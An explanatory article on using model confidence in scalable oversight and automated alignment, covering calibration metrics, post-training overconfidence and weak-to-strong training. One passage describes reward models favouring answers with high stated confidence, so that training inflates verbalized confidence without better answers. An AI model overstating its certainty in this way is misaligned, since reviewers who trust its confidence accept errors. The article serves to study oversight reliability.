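# Model confidence as a signal in scalable oversight and automated alignment, and what happens when calibration fails

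## What a confidence signal is and when it is calibrated

A confidence signal is any number from an AI model that someone uses to estimate how likely the model's answer is to be right. Its simplest use is deciding which answers people should check. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 forum posts by whether they break a rule, and gives each label a confidence between 0 and 1. People review the 3,000 labels with confidence below 0.9 and accept the other 7,000 without review. If each confidence matches the probability that its label is right, at most about 700 of the accepted labels are wrong. If only 80% of the accepted labels are right, the reviewers miss 1,400 errors.

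*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at TikTok that labels about 200,000 videos a day. It accepts the model's label when the predicted probability of a violation is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and people label the rest. For sexually suggestive content, a search over pairs of thresholds found one that let the model settle 38.2% of videos, a theoretical ceiling, with overall quality no worse than human labelling alone. The reported reduction in human labour is 27% for this content and 52% and 85% for two other kinds. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling historical documents, calls this kind of selective review the dominant way of combining language models with human annotators.

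Researchers who train AI systems use model confidence in both scalable oversight and automated alignment. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that a human or weaker supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. Automated alignment means using models to label data, judge outputs or do research for training other models, with few human labels. In both, researchers can use a model's confidence to correct a weak supervisor's labels, replace human labels altogether, provide the reward in training, or choose which judgments to send to a stronger reviewer.

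How far the number deserves that trust depends partly on the model's training. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training lowers a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that, in expectation, this loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or reasoner: instruction tuning on example requests and answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains against a reward model fitted to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains on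 whether a final answer passes an automatic check. The reward-based stages optimize something other than that loss and often leave a model overconfident.

### Ways of reading confidence from a model

The most direct signal is token probability. A model's probability for a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

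and people often take the $T$-th root so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. This works best when the answer is a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic and the historical starting point for most of this work, gave base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that the whole answer was "(A)" or "(B)". In that format the largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well across very different tasks, and the match improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It got worse when the model had to write out the option in full. It also got worse when one option became "none of the above", which even the largest model picked too rarely.

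With two candidate answers, A and B, a convenient form of the same signal is the logit margin, the difference between their log-probabilities, $m = \log p(A) - \log p(B)$. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and for single-token answers, the difference in logits equals the difference in log-probabilities. If A and B are the only options, A's probability is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so margins of 0, 2 and 4.6 correspond to probabilities of 50%, 88% and 99%.

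Confidence in a free-form answer is harder to measure because the same meaning can be worded in many ways. Kadavath and colleagues addressed this by having the model evaluate its own answer. After the model answers, a second prompt presents the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability the model assigns to (A) is called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, the scores were poor and clustered near 50%. Adding examples helped, and including five sampled answers to the same question helped further on short-answer tasks. The largest model's answers with P(True) above 0.5 were then correct much more often than its answers overall. However, models of every size separated right answers from wrong ones more easily when the answers came from a smaller model, perhaps because a model's own mistakes lie close to its boundary between right and wrong. This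 complicates any method in which a model checks its own answers. The same study also trained an extra output layer, using 30 sampled answers per question, to predict from the question alone how likely the model is to answer correctly. This score is called P(IK), for "I know".

Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes out, as in "I am 80% sure". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that anyone can elicit it for almost any task, that it is sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and that for instruction-tuned models it sometimes tracks accuracy better than raw probabilities do. However, *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), whose method divides labelling work between two models and human annotators, found that a score computed from logits was more reliable than a verbalized one. I think these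 findings are compatible, because the two signals need not agree and a good result for one is weak evidence about the other.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning (with text matching or a second model), and defined semantic confidence as the share of responses in the largest group. If 35 of 50 responses amount to "Paris", whether as "Paris" or "It's Paris", the semantic confidence is 0.7. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on this measure, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Their explanation is that a base model with 70% semantic confidence and 60% accuracy could lower its training loss just by moving probability away from its most common answer, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

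Token probabilities, logit margins and P(True) require access to the model's probabilities, while verbalized and semantic confidence need only text. This difference hardly matters to anyone with the model's weights, but it often determines which signals outside users can use. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to calling Claude models through OpenAI's software kit, lists the request for log-probabilities as ignored. The same interface returns one response per request, so 50 samples take 50 requests. On OpenAI's developer forum, a post in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message for GPT-5-series models saying that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted log-probabilities as a confidence signal for classification labels had to set reasoning effort to "none". According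 to these user reports, a user can get either reasoning or log-probabilities from these models, but not both.

### Measuring calibration

A signal is calibrated when confidence and accuracy agree: of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. Guo and colleagues write the perfect case as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite sample can check this at every value of $p$, so the usual tests group answers into bins of similar confidence. Here are ten invented answers, six of them right, in bins of width 0.1 (the empty bins are left out).

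| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.98 right, 0.96 right, 0.94 wrong, 0.92 right | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.78 right, 0.75 wrong, 0.72 right | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.58 wrong, 0.55 right, 0.52 wrong | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence, one point per bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here fall below it, which is the mark of overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the picture to one number, the average gap weighted by the share of answers in each bin:

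$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| = 0.4(0.20) + 0.3(0.083) + 0.3(0.217) = 0.17.$$

The choice of bins can change the ECE substantially. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Applied to the same ten answers, this method puts one in each bin and raises the ECE to 0.39. Ten answers is a very small sample, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list sensitivity to binning and statistical bias among the measure's general faults.

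The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower is better. The ten answers score 0.239, and the single wrong answer at 0.94 accounts for more than a third of that. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, and giving every answer 0.6, the overall accuracy, would score 0.24. The overconfidence has therefore cancelled almost all the benefit of distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

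The scores partly separate the right answers from the wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well they do this. It is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, and it would be about 0.5 if the scores were unrelated to correctness. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.71.

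These averages don't show how many errors have confidence above a given threshold. A high-confidence error is a wrong answer whose confidence is above the threshold for trusting an answer, like the one at 0.94 in the table if the threshold is 0.9. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) counted such errors in hate-speech classifiers for TikTok. When the training labels came from language models, between 11% and 39% of the classifiers' errors had confidence above 0.90, depending on the labelling model and the classifier. Classifiers trained on the full set of human labels were less confident in their errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them, so anyone who wants such figures for a current model will probably have to compute them.

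### How calibration and ranking come apart

Suppose two models each label the 10,000 items with 70% accuracy. One gives every label a confidence of 0.70. Its ECE is 0 because its confidence equals its accuracy, and its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong labels get the same score. Its confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help a reviewer choose which labels to check.

The other model gives a confidence of 0.99 to every right label and 0.97 to every wrong one. Its average confidence is 0.984 against an accuracy of 0.70, so its ECE is about 0.28, but its AUROC is 1. If people review only the labels with confidence below 0.9, they review nothing and accept 3,000 wrong labels. Raising the threshold to 0.98 means they review exactly those 3,000. The useless model has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.21 against 0.28, even though this model is better for choosing which labels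 to review, provided someone has enough labelled examples to find the right threshold.

Ranking and calibration also differ in real signals, though less sharply. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia questions and tested it on arithmetic, it ranked the arithmetic questions better than the trivia (AUROC 0.928 against 0.864), but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic (0.194 against 0.151). Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training raised the arithmetic AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042, so the problem had mostly been the level of the scores rather than their ranking.

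### What a method may need from the signal

A miscalibrated signal can still be useful, depending on how a method uses it. Five properties matter, and a signal can have some without the others.

1. Correct ranking: right answers score above wrong ones. This can be enough when labelled examples are available to set the threshold. HyPAC sends items with low uncertainty to a fast model, the middle range to a slower reasoning model and the rest to people. To place the two cuts, it obtains human labels for a random part of a calibration set, computes an upper bound on the error for each pair of cuts, and keeps the cheapest pair whose bound stays under a chosen tolerance. The score need not be a probability at all. A poor ranking sends more work to people, but the error bound still holds as long as new items resemble the calibration set. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Zeng and colleagues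 report costs 78.51% below expert labelling of everything, with error under 5%.

2. Correct probability levels: 0.9 means right nine times in ten. A method needs this when the number itself enters a calculation, or when it applies a fixed cut such as 0.9 without labels to check it. Soft labels, which are training targets given as probabilities instead of a yes or no, are one case. A target of 0.97 for claims that are true 70% of the time teaches the wrong thing even if the ranking is perfect.

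3. A majority answer that is right: the most common of many sampled answers is the correct one. Methods that use this answer as a label can tolerate bad calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models reasoning step by step through grade-school mathematics had a most common answer that was almost always correct, though its share of the samples was far below 100%. The danger is agreement on a mistake. At TikTok, Chen and colleagues decided against adding a second or third model as annotator because it often gave the same label as the first, which leaves a majority vote little to correct.

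4. Comparable scores across kinds of input: 0.8 on one task is worth about as much as 0.8 on another. Suppose right and wrong trivia answers score 0.9 and 0.7, while right and wrong arithmetic answers score 0.6 and 0.4. Ranking is perfect within each task, yet no single threshold works for both. The trivia-trained P(IK) failed in this way on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Its scores there were uniformly low, with a Brier score of 0.431, well behind the 0.25 that a constant 0.5 would earn. The ranking had suffered too, with an AUROC of 0.606.

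5. A signal that survives being optimized: it keeps its meaning once training pushes on it. If confidence is the reward, the reward can rise because more answers are right or because the same answers get higher scores. Guo and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers trained on an ordinary loss. Once a network classified nearly all its training examples correctly, it could lower the loss further by raising its confidence, and its probabilities on new images deteriorated even as its accuracy on them improved. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single rescaling of the logits largely repaired the calibration of their RLHF models on three evaluations, but they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort it in ways that rescaling cannot fix.

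## How post-training changes a model's confidence

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the lettered options of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with how often those options were right. Before post-training, the points lay almost on the diagonal and the ECE was 0.007. Afterwards it was 0.074, about ten times as high, though still modest compared with the gaps researchers have since measured in open models. The plots compare GPT-4 before and after all of its post-training, so they don't show which stage harmed calibration. Researchers have looked for causes in open models, because anyone can download both their base and tuned versions.

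### Why base models are calibrated

The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues give for calibration in base models, that training tends to make easy improvements, has an exact form. Take all the questions on which a base model's most common answer has semantic confidence $c$, and suppose that this answer is right with frequency $a$. Now multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to 1. The average training loss on these questions changes by

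$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\tau.$$

The slope of this expression at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$, so unless confidence equals accuracy, a small reweighting in one direction lowers the loss. With $c = 0.7$ and $a = 0.6$, the best reweighting multiplies the answer's probability by about 0.64 before rescaling, which lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no reweighting of this kind lowers its loss.

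There are only partial proofs that training finds the improvement. A language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as an answer, it has to lower the probability of "Paris" as a first word, but also of "It's" where "Paris" would follow, and so on for every wording. To do this, the model must be able to estimate from the question alone how likely it is to end up at each answer. This is easy when the answer is a capital city, but usually not when it emerges after ten lines of working on a word problem. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but does not predict it for models trained on a different kind of loss or models that reason before they answer.

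The condition concerns only the model's own answers, so testing it doesn't require an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained those weights to predict, from the question alone, the spread of answers the model would give. The models that could learn this well were also better calibrated.

Their main experiment covers more than 650 combinations of model, answer style and dataset. The models have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and include base and instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning (chain-of-thought). Two of the datasets test mathematics (GSM8K, which has grade-school problems, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two test factual knowledge (TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, whose questions were hard for earlier OpenAI models).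 Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without chain-of-thought, whether in a phrase or a full sentence and regardless of their accuracy. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

Chain-of-thought made even base models miscalibrated on the mathematical datasets, but they were underconfident. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems. Models are thus usually overconfident after post-training, and the exceptions are mostly tasks that are easy for the model.

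The same work compares three versions of Mistral-7B, which are the base model, the model after supervised tuning on example answers, and the model after further training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated and the other two were better, which suggests that the DPO stage was responsible. This fits the theory, because supervised tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO does not, but the result comes from a single family of 7-billion-parameter models.

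### Errors above the threshold

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted high-confidence errors in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 22,267 short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, the latter of which is built from Wikidata and includes many obscure subjects. The paper measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities and counted a wrong answer as a high-confidence error if its confidence was above 0.95. The third column below is calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers above that threshold.

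| Model (base → tuned) | High-confidence errors | Share of answers at 0.95 or above that are wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

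The tuned models gave more answers, both right and wrong, a confidence of 0.95 or above. Mistral-7B went from 2,475 such answers to 5,499, so part of the increase in errors comes from the larger number of answers. The third column removes that effect. Someone who trusted every base-model answer at 0.95 or above would have been wrong about 3% or 4% of the time, roughly as that confidence implies. With the tuned models, they would have been wrong between 11% and 26% of the time.

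Every count in Huang and colleagues' tables shows several times as many high-confidence errors after tuning, but the tables are inconsistent, so the exact multiples are less reliable than the direction. The base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B has 38 high-confidence errors in the main comparison, 23 in a breakdown by dataset and 63 in a comparison of training stages. Its accuracy falls after tuning in the main comparison but rises in the breakdown. For Qwen3-8B, high-confidence errors increase 35-fold in one table and tenfold in another. If the accuracy figures in the main comparison are right, lower accuracy also accounts for some of the rise in ECE. Mistral-Nemo-12B lost ten percentage points of accuracy, which is a large part of its 25-point increase in ECE.

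### What makes post-trained models overconfident

One cause is a bias in the reward models used for RLHF. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that these models tend to score responses with high stated confidence above others, regardless of their quality. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question and can end its answer with "confidence: 6/10" or "confidence: 9/10". If the reward model always scores the second ending higher, training will make that ending more common without improving the answers. This explains inflated verbalized confidence and assertive wording well, but it explains less completely why the probability of a bare "B" on a multiple-choice test should rise, since that answer contains no confident wording to reward.

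A more basic cause is the difference between maximizing reward and matching probabilities. Imagine a group of questions that a model can't tell apart, where answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the rest. Let $q$ be the probability the model puts on A. The pretraining loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$. If the model instead earns a reward of 1 for each right answer, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

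which is highest at $q = 1$. The model is then certain of A and right 60% of the time. RLHF usually includes a penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. With the standard penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and a starting probability of 0.6, the best $q$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} + \frac{0.2}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ this gives $q = 0.92$. The penalty limits the overconfidence without removing it.

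In a related argument about RLVR, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that, unless training also rewards varied output, the best policy for a question puts all its probability on one correct response. Their detailed proof supports a weaker claim. The objective is the total probability of correct responses, so any distribution that puts all its probability on correct responses maximizes it. Collapse onto a single correct response is therefore optimal but not required. A model that is certain of a correct answer is also perfectly calibrated on that question. The proposition leads to overconfidence only if, as they go on to argue, large logit margins learned on training questions carry over to similar new questions where the same confident response is wrong. That is plausible, but the proposition doesn't establish it.

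Their measurements are more persuasive. They trained Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training, on mathematics problems with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Mean confidence rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and the ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. The ECE can therefore fall even as a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

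Ma and colleagues therefore also report a measure restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This measure exceeds the ECE, which is impossible under their printed formula, so they must have averaged over the overconfident bins alone. If so, the model became more overconfident in the range where it was overconfident.

DPO has its own version of the problem. Let $\Delta$ be how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a logit into a probability, and its slope is

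$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

This is negative for every finite $\Delta$. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ drops from 0.5 at the start to 0.018 when $\beta\Delta = 4$, but it never reaches zero, so further training keeps widening the gap even when the model has no knowledge that distinguishes the two answers. Huang and colleagues tested this by training Mistral-7B for ten passes over the same preference data. High-confidence errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. On Qwen3-8B, however, the margins did not show runaway growth. The formula allows unlimited growth, but the actual amount depends on the model and the length of training.

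The chat format makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, with and without the template that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the template and 0.220 with it, so most of the increase on these questions came from the changed weights.

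The evidence on open factual questions is more mixed. Huang and colleagues claim that the weights are again the main cause of high-confidence errors, but their counts support this only weakly. Removing the template cut these errors in the tuned LLaMA-3-8B from 637 to 108, compared with 18 in the base model. The template therefore accounts for about 85% of the increase over the base model in LLaMA-3-8B, about two thirds in Qwen3-8B and about half in Mistral-7B. Even without it, all three tuned models made at least four times as many high-confidence errors as their base versions.

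The format may affect confidence partly by making the answer appear to come from the model or from the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each tuned model a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. P(True) was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. Percentages the models wrote out were 18.1 points higher, and ratings in words such as "high" were 26.8 points higher. The differences varied a lot between models, and Llama 3.1 70B's written percentage moved by only 1.5 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points.

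Confidence was higher when the answers were in the assistant's turn than when they were in the user's turn. Only one of the four options can be right, so their confidences should sum to 100%. The average totals were between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on how the model gave its confidence, and between 135% and 243% in the user's turn. A model might reasonably trust an answer more for having produced it, since its chosen answer is more often right than a random option, but that can't justify the difference here because the experimenters put every option in the assistant's turn, right or wrong. The bias adds to a more general overconfidence, and it matters most for methods in which a model grades its own work.

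### Supervised tuning, DPO and GRPO compared

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) applied different training methods to the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with the same data, to separate the methods' effects. The seven tasks included commonsense questions, news classification, trivia and grade-school mathematics. For classification, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total for all permitted labels. For the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No", a method close to P(True).

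| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average of seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | ECE ÷ error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.75 | 0.806 |
| Supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.19 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.70 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.63 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues say that GRPO and DPO degrade the reliability of confidence. The averages don't fully support this, since both methods lowered the ECE. The fourth column helps explain the drop. A model with confidence 1.0 in everything has an ECE equal to its error rate, so an overconfident model's ECE falls whenever its accuracy improves. Relative to the remaining errors, GRPO left overconfidence nearly unchanged and DPO reduced it somewhat. AUROC barely changed under GRPO and fell under DPO, most sharply in mathematics, from 0.773 to 0.629.

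The experiment also started from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so it can't show a well-calibrated model losing its calibration. It did show that supervised tuning made confidence far more accurate, while the other two methods did not. But the comparison favours supervised tuning, because its training data covered the same seven tasks and the self-evaluation question.

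Tülu 3's developers published the models from every intermediate stage of training, so each stage can be compared with the base model. Huang and colleagues tested all four stages on their factual questions. The base model made 63 high-confidence errors, the supervised stage 258, the DPO stage 621 and the final RLVR stage 852. As a share of all answers at 0.95 or above, the errors rose from 4% to 8%, then 12% and 13%. Because each stage builds on the one before, the figures don't show what RLVR would have done to a model that had skipped DPO.

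The increase at the supervised stage is compatible with the theory. Supervised tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but that loss matches probabilities only to the data used in training. If the tuning examples consistently show an assistant answering without hesitation, a model can fit them well and still become overconfident about obscure facts they don't cover. Xie and colleagues got their strong result by tuning on the same tasks they tested. Supervised tuning is therefore least likely to harm calibration when its data resemble the questions the model will later answer.

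A second series in the same study, starting from Mistral-7B, shows that writing style alone can change the number of errors above a confidence threshold. The base model made 186 high-confidence errors, compared with 13 after supervised tuning and 655 after DPO. The supervised model answered in sentences of about ten tokens, where the base model had written three. Ordinary words in those sentences, such as "official", have many possible substitutes, so they pulled the average token probability below 0.95, even though the model had become considerably more certain about its first token.

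### Lost calibration and lost ranking

Much of the damage from post-training is to the level of the confidence scores rather than to how they rank answers. Across five open post-trained models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues found average AUROCs between 0.749 and 0.810, so confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. But the scores had bunched near 0 and 1, and average expected calibration errors (ECEs) were between 0.111 and 0.256.

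In a trivia test, this bunching left almost no way to choose how cautious the model should be. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct look up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25.0% to 30.6%. After supervised tuning, the same change raised it from 1.6% to 83.5%. Before that tuning, 69.4% of answers had a confidence of 0.9 or more, but only 54.2% of all answers were right, so at least 22% of the confident answers must have been wrong. The original scores were still useful for finding the worst answers.

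Post-training can also make confidence worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. In the experiment of Ma and colleagues, GRPO lowered the AUROC of token-based confidence from 0.796 to 0.749, a small drop compared with the growth in confidence. Huang and colleagues report a much larger drop for semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning and is closely related to semantic confidence. Its AUROC was 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones, hardly better than chance. They also found that for 68.4% of the tuned models' high-confidence errors, repeated sampling produced the same wrong answer.

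Self-evaluation can also be unreliable. In a result from June 2026, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.47 on Qwen3-1.7B, slightly worse than chance, so it can't be used to rank answers in that setting. This is weak evidence about larger models or other prompts. Qwen3-4B had AUROCs of 0.773 to 0.863 on the three tasks where Xie and colleagues used self-evaluation, and Kadavath and colleagues had found that P(True) depends heavily on examples in the prompt.

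The way confidence is calculated from a model's output probabilities can also affect how well it works as a signal. For Gemma-3-4B on trivia, Xie and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.520 from the probability of "Yes" alone and 0.775 after dividing it by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". An AUROC near 0.5 may therefore result from the model, the prompt or the calculation, and users can find out whether the signal works in their own setting only by testing it on labelled examples.

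### Asking the model for a probability

Even when post-training distorts a model's token probabilities, the model can often still state a sensible probability in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of confidence on three question-answering datasets, using RLHF models including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. Verbalized confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities, and its ECE was often about half as large.

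Later results are less encouraging. In all six tuned models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested in the chat format, the percentages the model wrote out were worse calibrated than P(True), with ECEs of 0.41 to 0.71 against 0.11 to 0.65. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding by Tian and colleagues, who asked about answers the models had chosen and compared the stated numbers with the probabilities of those answers, not with P(True). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options in turn, three of which are always wrong, so a model that habitually writes "90%" does very badly.

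The comparison by Ma and colleagues is closer to Tian and colleagues' original, because it uses the model's own answers and output probabilities. On the five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.435 with verbalized confidence and 0.311 with token-based confidence. After GRPO, the figures were 0.372 and 0.248. The gap in ranking was wider: after GRPO, verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.532, against 0.749 for token-based confidence. These results cover one 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, while the 2023 models were answering factual questions. But they do show that the advantage Tian and colleagues found for verbalized confidence does not hold for every post-trained model, and that in some models verbalized confidence has lost its ability to rank answers as well as its calibration.

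## Weak-to-strong training with a confidence loss

People can check and label data for many of the tasks that today's models do, but they may not be able to for models that know more than them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small language model in place of the human. The small model labels a set of examples, and a much larger model trains on those labels. If the larger model becomes more accurate than its teacher, people may likewise be able to train models that surpass them. One of their methods uses the larger model's own predictions to overrule some of the teacher's labels, which makes it an early test of model confidence as a tool for oversight.

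### The setup and its measure

The researchers split a dataset in half and fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on the true labels of one half. The supervisor then labels the other half with probabilities (soft labels). A large base model, the student, trains only on those soft labels. For comparison, a separate copy of the large model trains on true labels. Its accuracy, the strong ceiling, represents what the student could achieve if training brought out its full ability at the task.

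Performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between its teacher and that ceiling:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the weak supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student at 57% would have a PGR of −0.1, because it would be less accurate than its supervisor. The PGR is sensitive to small changes in the student's accuracy when the supervisor is close to the ceiling. If the gap is five points, one point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.2.

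Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested the models on 22 language datasets (recast as yes-or-no questions with balanced classes), on chess puzzles, and on the private comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students that simply trained on the weak labels nearly always beat their teachers. The largest students often had a PGR above 50% on the language tasks, but PGR on reward modelling was usually about 10%.

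A student can beat its teacher because pretraining has already taught it much of what it needs, so the weak labels only have to indicate the task. But it is trained to copy the teacher, errors included, and with unlimited data it should do so perfectly, for a PGR of zero. The experiments showed signs of this on the language tasks, where students got worse toward the end of training as they learned their teachers' mistakes. Stopping at the best true accuracy raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over the end of training, though this isn't a usable method because it requires the true labels.

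### How the confidence loss works

The auxiliary confidence loss is meant to let the student disagree. Let $f(x)$ be the student's probability that the answer to example $x$ is yes, and $f_w(x)$ the weak supervisor's. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f(x), f_w(x)\bigr) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\bigr),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for fitting a predicted probability to a target. The hardened prediction $\hat f_t(x)$ is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. So the student trains partly on the teacher's label and partly on its own answer, rounded to full certainty.

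The researchers set the threshold separately for each batch of training examples, so that exactly half the examples lie above it, rather than fixing it at 0.5. In a batch of 32, the 16 examples with the highest probabilities get a hardened prediction of 1, whatever those probabilities are. This stops the student from drifting towards the same answer for every example, but it assumes that about half the true answers are yes.

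The weight $\alpha$ rises linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training and then stays there. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The warm-up gives the student some time to learn the task from the teacher's labels before its own predictions get much weight.

Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms are equal to a single cross-entropy with the mixed target

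$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_t(x).$$

Suppose that $\alpha = 0.75$, the weak label is a confident no ($f_w = 0$) and the student's prediction is above the threshold. The target is $0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$. The loss is lowest when the student gives yes a probability of 0.75, so training pulls a prediction of 0.95 down toward 0.75 and a prediction of 0.6 up toward it. In both cases the answer stays yes.

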